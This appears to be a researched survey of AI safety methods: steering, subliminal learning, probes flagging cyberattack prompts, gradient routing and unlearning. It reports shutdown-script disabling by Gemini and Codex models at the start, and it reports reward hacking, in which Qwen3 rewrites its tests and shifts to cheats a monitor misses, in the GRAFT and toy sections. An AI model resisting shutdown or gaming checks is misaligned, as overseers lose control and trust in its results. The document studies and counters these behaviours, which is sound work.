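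Sometimes even steering is more than the problem needs. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro would occasionally disable a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model always complied. They never had to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the same instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

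The team prefers simple methods partly because of the demands of production. Each added component brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and the team warns that "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." The earlier Gemini steering trial also supported this preference.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that asking researchers for a route to impact in advance steers them away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument concerns where one more researcher would help most, and it thinks curiosity-driven work already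 attracts too many people. That claim is hard to check, but the record on SAEs supports the narrower point that a team can improve a technical score for a long time without learning whether the method is useful.

### Steering as an experimental tool

Researchers can also use steering to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. If they suspect that a direction in the model's activations causes a behaviour, they can check whether adding the direction produces the behaviour and whether removing it stops the behaviour. A prompt can't perform the removal test, because no instruction deletes one component of the activations and leaves the rest unchanged.

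In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used steering in this way to study a strange effect of distillation. Turner's collaborator Alex Cloud and other researchers had found that when a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, which they called subliminal learning. The 2026 study is only partly Google DeepMind research. Three of its co-authors are on Nanda's team, but the two lead authors are at Stanford and MATS supported the work.

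In the main experiments, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 3 4B, given an instruction such as "You love cats". The teacher generated number sequences, and the researchers filtered out any that might refer to cats. They then finetuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples with a small LoRA and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

Two vectors summarise what happened inside. With $h_0$ for the activations of the original model, $x$ for a number prompt and $s$ for the system prompt, they are

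$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

The teacher's direction is the average change that the instruction makes to the activations, and the student's direction is the average change that training on the numbers makes. The student's direction moved closer to the teacher's during training. In students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed at about 0.1.

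The researchers added and removed each vector to test whether it had a causal effect, which alignment alone doesn't show. When they deleted the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student, even though the instruction about cats was still in place. When they instead removed the instruction and steered the original model with the vector, students trained on the numbers it wrote picked up the preference. Replacing the student's component along its own vector with the original model's component removed more than half of the effect.

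They repeated all four tests with a teacher that they had finetuned, rather than instructed, to prefer cats. Its students named cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data.

| Test with the finetuned teacher | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer the original model with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it writes the numbers | Students acquire 50% of the preference |
| Remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it writes the numbers | No transfer |
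| Steer the original model with $v_{\text{student}}$ when asking about animals | Produces 58% of the preference |
| Remove $v_{\text{student}}$ from the trained student | Removes over 80% of the preference |

A single direction therefore accounts for much of the effect but not all of it, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test, so the results show that adding the direction works at some setting, but the percentages might change at another.

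They propose that a steering vector changes a model's output in two ways. The cat vector makes the model talk about cats, and it also causes small, model-specific quirks in unrelated text. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the quirks. A student that learns to imitate the quirks does so by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This would also explain why the effect rarely passes between different models, since their quirks differ. When the team steered OLMo, another open model, with its own vectors, OLMo became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

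The account predicts that a preference for an animal will transfer only if that animal's vector can steer the original model. Across 16 animals in Qwen, steering success and the student's later preference had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model at all, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, because their vector steered well but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten. Even random vectors seemed to pass from teacher to student, judging by activations and prediction errors, but with no recognisable trait attached.

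The effect depends on how the student learns. It appeared with LoRA and an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update for each parameter separately. It did not appear when the team trained all the weights, or with plain gradient descent, where a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal along the vector. Gemma also showed the effect much less than Qwen did. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), a follow-up, treats the student's task as recovering a known steering vector from noisy evidence. Correcting for how strongly the model's output responds to different directions brought the recovered vector substantially closer to the true one. This fits the result about Adam, since in both cases the raw gradient is a poor estimate of the vector's direction until it is rescaled.

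### Detecting cyberattack requests in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts people send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training the model to refuse is not reliable enough, and having a second language model of similar ability check every prompt could double the cost. A probe costs much less because it uses activations Gemini has already computed.

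Cybersecurity prompts are hard for any classifier because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The harmless test prompts included requests to review code for vulnerabilities and to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The team trained its probes on activations from halfway through the model, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. It then tested them on other kinds of input, including conversations that become malicious over several turns and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. For the long-context tests, the team buried a request in code from public repositories, which brought most prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

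The averaging probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts because the many harmless tokens pulled the average down. If the three tokens from the earlier example come after 997 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average falls from 2 to −0.99 and the probe's estimate drops from 0.73 to 0.12, although the harmful request hasn't changed. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88%. Its weights must add up to 1, so many tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few important ones.

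An obvious fix is to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average. The team calls its version MultiMax. It catches nearly every long attack, but a million harmless tokens also give the probe a million chances to find one that looks suspicious. One variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The design that the team selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

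$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. A short harmful passage now scores the same however much code surrounds it, and a single odd token has less influence. The selected probe combines ten such sets of scores and weights.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column combines all the tests into a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

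| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
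| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it needed 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at taking a maximum. Ranking the candidates on a few long prompts helped the search.

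The moving-average probe, which researchers at Anthropic had proposed, missed very few attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it unusable. The new designs flagged far fewer of these conversations, but they still missed about a quarter or more of the multi-turn attacks. Only 41 of the training prompts were multi-turn attacks, so more data might help. The rewritten attacks are a harder problem. The selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

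In their main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error than any of the probes, which doesn't support their claim that one probe beat every language model they tested. They also make the fairer claim that the best probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The uncertainty is also large, because the team trained each probe design from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Another 100 starts could have given a noticeably different result. Choosing a good design mattered more than 13 times as much as choosing a good start.

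### Combining the probe with a language model

The best results came from combining the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to Flash to check. With 8% of prompts passed on, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If prompts cost roughly the same to check, that means passing on only about 2% of them.

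The findings informed what Kramár and colleagues call the "successful deployment" of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. They credit a separate group of Google engineers, the Gemini Introspection workstream, with adding probes to the production system. They don't present the selected probe as the deployed one, so the error rates above may not describe the live system. Even so, the lab clearly adopted an activation-based method in its safety practice, which it never did with trained steering vectors.

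### Why reading may be easier to deploy than writing

A probe leaves the model's answers unchanged until it flags something, so a mistake about one prompt affects only that prompt. A constant steering vector changes every answer, including those that were already good. A developer can also run a new probe on real traffic for weeks without acting on its output, to see how often it would raise a false alarm. Steering can't be tested this way because its effects exist only in the altered answers.

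Probes are also easier to measure and adjust. Researchers can measure a probe's false positive and false negative rates directly on a set of labelled prompts, then trade one against the other by moving the threshold, without retraining. Changing a steering vector's strength can alter fluency, accuracy and tone at once, and someone has to judge long answers to detect those changes. A probe also fits easily into a chain of checks because it outputs a single number. The cascade works because this score shows which prompts need a closer look.

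Saving compute is a stronger reason to use probes than steering, because of the alternatives to each rather than any inherent difference between reading and writing activations. Steering competes with prompts and LoRA, which already take little compute, while a probe competes with a second language model reading every prompt, so it can be somewhat less accurate and still be worth using.

Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with steering, and one deployment and one abandoned trial are weak evidence for a general rule. Both methods need a production system that gives access to activations, and both may need refitting when the developer retrains the model. The steering trial was meant to improve answers, which a probe can't do.

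A production probe could control when conditional steering adds its vector. However, refusing is simpler than steering when the request is to break into somebody's network.

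## Gradient routing: choosing where a network learns

Steering and probes are applied to a network that has already been trained, so the user has to find a direction in its activations that represents the right concept. Gradient routing is applied during training and controls which parts of the network learn from which data. If most of what a model learns about viruses ends up in a few hundred known neurons, the developer can delete those neurons after training, or monitor them to see when the model is using that knowledge.

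### How the mask works

The method takes one line of code. Whenever a chosen layer has computed its activations $a$, the program replaces them with

$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{sg}(a)$$

where $m$ is the mask and sg is the stop-gradient from consistency training, which affects only backpropagation. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the network makes the same prediction with or without the mask. On the way back, only the first term passes a gradient on:

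$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

With a mask of 1, the weights that produced the activation learn as usual, and with a mask of 0, they learn nothing through that activation. A negative mask reverses the gradient, so that part of the network gets slightly worse at the example.

Suppose a network has two hidden units. Each multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5, and the output is the sum of their activations, 1 + 1 = 2. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 4 and the gradient for each weight is $2 \times (2-4) \times 2 = -8$. At a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.9 and the output to 3.6. With a mask of (1, 0), only the first weight rises, and the output is 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. With repeated training on this example, the first weight approaches 1.5 and its unit's activation approaches 3. Deleting that unit then reduces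 the output to about 1, the second unit's unchanged activation.

Cloud and colleagues define the method more generally, with a separate weight $\alpha$ for every connection in the network's computation and every data point. The routed gradient for a quantity $v$ is then

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{v,u}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

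where the sum covers every quantity $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. In practice, the team masked only a few layers and mostly chose masks by broad category, such as "this story mentions trees".

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Cloud and colleagues used a code of 32 numbers, and routed images of the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 and images of 5 to 9 to the last 16. They also penalised large values in the code, which encourages a network to leave unneeded entries at zero.

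To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. If routing worked, this decoder should fail on digits 0 to 4. The table gives its average error per pixel.

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalty | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalty, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
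| Trained only on 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trained only on 5–9, with penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing and the penalty produced a clean split only when used together. In the fourth row, an autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 still encoded them well, so leaving data out doesn't guarantee that a network will lack the ability. In a post about the paper, Cloud and colleagues use this result to argue that filtering the data can't produce a specialised code. That holds only without the penalty, because filtering with the penalty, shown in the last row, came fairly close to a split. Routing has the advantage that the complete code still handles all ten digits.

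The same approach also split an image classifier with 100 categories, but the classifier became significantly less accurate, apparently because of the routing.

### The "California" dimension

The team then trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights aligned with that entry. "California" ranked first, followed by tokens such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds" were also in the top 300, along with some apparent noise such as "timeout" and "villain".

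This gave the team a steering vector with a single non-zero number in a position they had chosen before training. Without steering, none of five samples of the model's text mentioned California. When they added −30 to the entry after layer 10, four of five did. The steered text was less accurate, though. One sample began, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida."

### Expand, Route, Ablate

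To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. **Expand.** Before training, add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On forget data, the new neurons learn normally, while the original parts of those layers learn more slowly, not at all, or in reverse. Retain data update everything.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on retain data to repair some of the damage.

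The researchers' most detailed comparison used a small model trained on 400,000 children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", a fifth of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed the gradients from individual tokens according to how typical each token was of the forget set. In those stories, "tree" was fully routed, "bird" partially and "mom" hardly at all.

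Real labels are rarely complete, so in some runs the team hid the labels of part of the forget set and treated those stories as retain data. They compared gradient routing with three other methods. Data filtering trains a new model without the labelled forget stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a finished model's activations on forget data. DEMix gives the model separate "expert" modules for forget and retain data and later deletes the forget expert.

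Expand, Route, Ablate was the most effective method for making the model worse at the forget stories when any labels were missing, and it remained so after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and Expand, Route, Ablate matched RMU only after the researchers corrected for its general loss of quality. Deleting the extra neurons barely changed a control model that had gone through the same steps without routing, so the routing was responsible for the effect.

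The stories the models generated show the drop in quality. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree", a model trained without tree stories continued fluently but described the oak as a person: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The routed model wrote "So one day it got a yummy" and soon stopped making sense. Its response to a prompt about a kind girl named Lily was mostly fluent but still broke down in places. Some of the routed model's higher loss on tree stories therefore probably comes from damaged grammar rather than a lack of knowledge about trees.

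### Virology in a larger model

To test a more realistic target, the team trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on educational web text and some virology papers. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA", "vaccine" and "COVID", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons at first damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on virology and 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps, and afterwards on two virology examples for up to 20 steps, to see how much of the knowledge came back. At its lowest, the virology loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict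 those tokens.

A rise of 0.18 nats in loss means the model assigns the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, compared with 3% less on ordinary text. The difference is real, but it would be a weak safeguard against bioweapons. The team also had no filtered model of the same size to compare this model with.

### Absorption

In each of these language experiments, routing affected more than the labelled data. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that routing a little data to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider range of data, and that these features then help the model predict related unlabelled text. Since the model already predicts that text fairly well, the rest of the network would learn less from it.

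The two-unit network shows how this could work. Once the first unit supplies 3, the network gives the right answer, so training on an unlabelled copy of the example with a mask of (1, 1) produces an error of 0 and changes neither weight. If a developer had instead filtered out the labelled copies, the unlabelled one would have raised both weights.

The reserved neurons can absorb an example only if they are active while the model processes it. DEMix switches its forget expert off whenever a forget story has no label, so its other expert learns the material instead. That would explain why DEMix did badly when some labels were missing, even though, like gradient routing, it assigns data to particular parts of the network.

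Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering. A developer with perfect labels could leave the dangerous data out. But when labels are imperfect, filtering does nothing about the examples it misses, while routing may confine part of their effect to the chosen region of the network.

### Two shards in a grid

Gradient routing might also help when a developer can't reliably tell good behaviour from bad. Developers usually penalise the bad behaviour they detect, so training favours bad behaviour that escapes detection. This is an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it). Gradient routing uses detection only to decide which part of the network learns. Bad behaviour gets the same reward whether or not it is detected, so training doesn't favour hiding it.

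To test this, Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent on a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could see which of the two it had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could tell which squares were. When they penalised it for reaching the ghost under oversight and rewarded it for reaching either object in any other case, it learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer and not under oversight.

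The routed agent got the same reward for reaching the diamond square or the ghost square. Its network contained two expert modules, one for each square, and a gate that set how much weight each expert had. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they let only the matching expert learn and trained the gate to favour it. Otherwise, both experts learned. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond expert had any effect.

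With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the other methods did with 30%, and it had some success even with 1%. But when researchers later reran the experiment, the ordinary agent did nearly as well as the routed one if they stopped training before it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. They used some of the overseen episodes to decide when to stop, so the ordinary agent needed no extra oversight, and the paper's comparison is too favourable to routing.

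In their post, Cloud and colleagues call modules like these "shards". They suggest letting bad shards form during training and deleting them afterwards, instead of trying to prevent them. Shard theory had raised this possibility of choosing in advance where a shard will form. One reward had led to two separate tendencies, and the researchers could keep one without the other. The steered agent would still walk onto the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because removing its attraction to ghosts does not make it avoid them.

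The experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary networks contain shards, because the researchers built in the two modules and trained the gate to choose between them. When they left out either the gate or the routing, the agent did not reliably perform well.

### What routing costs

Cloud and colleagues reported that their results were sensitive to which tokens they routed, how many neurons they reserved, how fast the other neurons learned and how strong any penalty was. Each attempt to tune these settings means training a model from scratch, which may be too expensive at commercial scale. Even after careful tuning, the abilities the model was meant to keep suffered, and they suffered more when the team routed more data. The team considered this loss the most likely reason for the approach to fail.

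Some abilities may also overlap too much to separate. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and a security researcher has many of the same skills as a hacker. No choice of masks can remove this shared knowledge for one use and keep it for the other.

One way around this would be to isolate a disposition, such as the tendency to use hacking skills for harm, and leave the skills alone. Cloud and colleagues think dispositions would be easier to isolate, but removing them safely would be harder. Further training after the deletion could bring the bad disposition back. Without further training, the remaining modules may have to handle situations the deleted one used to handle, with no guarantee of doing it well.

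In *Selective modularity*, Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud (2025) set out a research agenda that followed from these problems. They had already found two improvements: masking the gradients of weights instead of activations, and occasionally training the model in the form it will have after part of it is deleted. They also proposed letting a language model learn to exploit flaws in its scoring, confining that habit to one part of the network, then deleting that part. Later projects took up all three ideas.

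### Selective gradient masking

The first two improvements became selective gradient masking (SGTM), described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025). Masking activations distorts learning in earlier layers because it blocks the gradient on its way to them. It also fails to protect the weights that come after the masked neurons. If each unit in the two-unit example had a trainable output weight of 1, the second unit's output weight would rise to 1.2 on the first update despite the mask.

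SGTM instead computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of chosen weights to zero just before the update. The developer reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget data and divides the training data into three groups.

| Data | Network used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled forget data | All of it | Reserved weights only |
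| Confidently labelled retain data | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain data | All of it | All weights |

The second row prepares the model for losing its reserved weights. The third makes absorption possible.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. SGTM retained more English and less Spanish than the 2024 method. Whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM also removed more Spanish than filtering did, but its English was worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

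They also measured how much the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leak of 0.7%, whereas filtering, by this definition, always leaks 100%. The leak got smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny.

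### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a model with 254 million parameters and English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles by topic, so a good deal of biology remained in articles with other labels. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also ended up better at neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, because strict filtering had removed most of the material on them. But it needed 5 to 6% more computation than a normally trained model to reach the same general ability.

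Shilov and colleagues then finetuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Finetuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU did badly because it mostly suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights. SGTM's tie with the strict filter slightly overstates its resistance to relearning, because the SGTM model was somewhat worse at everything and so had more to relearn. When the researchers compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model, trained for less time so that its general ability matched SGTM's, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. SGTM is therefore about as hard to reverse as weak filtering and far harder than RMU.

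The same study offers the most direct evidence for absorption. The team turned off all masking in the bilingual model and measured how strongly each new example would change the weights. Relative to their size, the reserved weights would change much more in response to Spanish than to English. But the other weights would change almost as much for Spanish as for English, which fits poorly with such a small leak. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

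### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Deleting knowledge for everyone is wasteful if some users have a good reason to need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that gives a model a removable module for each sensitive subject. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could then use the model with its virology module, which would be removed for everyone else.

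Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. When the model trained on virology, the virology module always learned, and the shared part of the network learned about half the time. The team compared GRAM with filtering and with a method that trained the shared network without any sensitive data and then added a small LoRA for each subject.

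The team scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss, so a score of 0.6 matches an ordinary model 60% of the way through training and a score of 1 matches a fully trained one. With complete labels, filtering, GRAM and LoRA scored about the same. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA needed the computation of one run. When the team switched on all four additions at once, GRAM's modules worked together, but LoRA's interfered with one another.

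The methods diverged when the team removed half of the labels. On the subjects that the models were supposed not to know, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Cloud's team had found the same advantage with children's stories, but this model was nearly 30 times as large. A score of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, partly because predicting a virology paper depends a good deal on knowing English.

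Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with complete labels at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's score for retained virology was anomalous at 5 billion, which the team attributes to poorly chosen settings. Their finetuning attack used only about half a million tokens, so a better-equipped attacker would probably recover more of the removed knowledge.

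A capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from material in a user's prompt. In a post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues answer that a company can monitor prompts, and that supplying millions of tokens of virology takes an attacker more resources than asking a model already trained on it. Monitoring doesn't help if the model's weights are public.

### Confining reward hacking

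The third idea in the agenda became a method called gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which Ward, Hu and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. GRAFT starts from an existing model, without repeating its original training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter.

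While the model practises a task, a monitor checks for reward hacking. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from everything else. Meanwhile, the retain adapter also trains alone on a similar task with no opportunity to cheat. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and it returned its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first method.

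Without any intervention, the model used that trick most of the time. When Ward and colleagues penalised the trick, the model stopped using it but learned to remove the rule about reusing numbers, which it did in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. Its success rate on a version of the task with no way to cheat was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so most of GRAFT's effect came from the routing.

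One rival method used steering. The researchers added a vector for reward hacking while the model trained and removed it afterwards, on the theory that the model would then have less need to learn the behavior itself. This reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

A toy experiment shows the danger of penalties. A small model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned a bonus for padding the answer with "actually" or "indeed". The monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed", so under a penalty the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

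Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered recordings each cheated about 30% of the time. The team points out that a model that ignores an explicit instruction may be unhelpful in other ways. Without the instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the other methods, and the team trained only one model per method.

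### Why GRAFT works, and when it may not

Absorption may not be the main reason for GRAFT's success. In the number puzzle, the model had already learned an easy way to cheat, so it gained little from finding another, and the tricks that the monitor couldn't see never became established. This effect would probably be weaker if a trick the monitor couldn't see earned more reward than the one it could. The effect also can't explain the result with Qwen3-32B, which learned from fixed recordings and had no chance to explore.

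A second possibility is that the forget adapter also makes undetected cheating more likely. The model then assigns such cheating a higher probability when it appears in training, so the retain adapter learns less from it. The third possibility is absorption, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, the updates did not separate clearly between the two adapters the way Shilov's team had reported. Roland and colleagues also leave open whether absorption explains their result with missing labels. Several experiments have now found an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete, but the explanation for it is less certain.

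GRAFT can also fail if the model learns to cheat every time, because it then never produces an honest solution to learn from. Useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. A reward penalty often produced better performance on the task itself than GRAFT did. In two of the six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without separate training of the retain adapter.

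### Who developed the method further

Most of the later work is connected to Anthropic, where Alex Cloud, the first author of the 2024 paper, now works. The SGTM paper also lists two of his co-authors at Anthropic: Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who had worked on the original method, and Nina Panickssery, the first author of the paper on contrastive activation addition. Igor Shilov, who led the project, was in the company's fellowship programme. Roland and most of the GRAM team work at AE Studio, but Cloud and another Anthropic researcher were co-authors, and Anthropic supplied computing power for the larger models. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models.

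GRAFT was another MATS project, with Turner and Cloud as advisers. By then Turner had left Google DeepMind, and the paper lists him at FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation. He is not an author of the SGTM or GRAM papers.

Neither the 2024 paper nor the three later ones list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, though the lab's Neel Nanda gave feedback on the 2024 paper and helped fund its experiments on larger models. Other teams at the lab may have worked on related methods, but the published work on gradient routing has come mainly from MATS, Anthropic and AE Studio.

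## Unlearning followed by distillation

Gradient routing requires a developer to decide before training what they might later want to remove. A developer who finds a dangerous capability in a finished model could filter the data and retrain from scratch, but that is expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it changes the finished model instead. It usually removes the capability from the model's answers, but a few steps of finetuning can bring it back.

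Lee and colleagues, a MATS team led by Turner and Cloud, found that the capability returns much more slowly in a fresh model trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The project grew partly out of work on gradient routing, during which Turner had suggested trying distillation. Cloud proposed combining distillation with unlearning, and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler got the first positive results.

### Suppressing a capability and removing it

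An unlearning method needs a forget set, which shows the capability to remove, and a retain set, which shows what the model should still do well. Lee and colleagues tried three methods. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) replaces the first term with a penalty that is lowest when the model gives every token equal probability on forget data. The third method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations instead.

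In one test, the team tried to remove a small model's Korean and keep its English. After 100 steps of MaxEnt, its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a loss of 12.45, so the model appeared to have lost all its Korean.

A relearning attack checks whether the capability is really gone. The tester finetunes the model on the forget set and measures how quickly the capability returns. A model that has lost its Korean should need about as much training as one that never learned any. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, the unlearning only suppressed its Korean.

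Lee's team ran each attack for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at every point. All three unlearning methods failed this test. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which benchmarked a wider range of methods, also found that unlearned models are vulnerable to finetuning, especially on the forgotten subject. GradDiff generally resisted that attack better than RMU.

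### The oracle experiment

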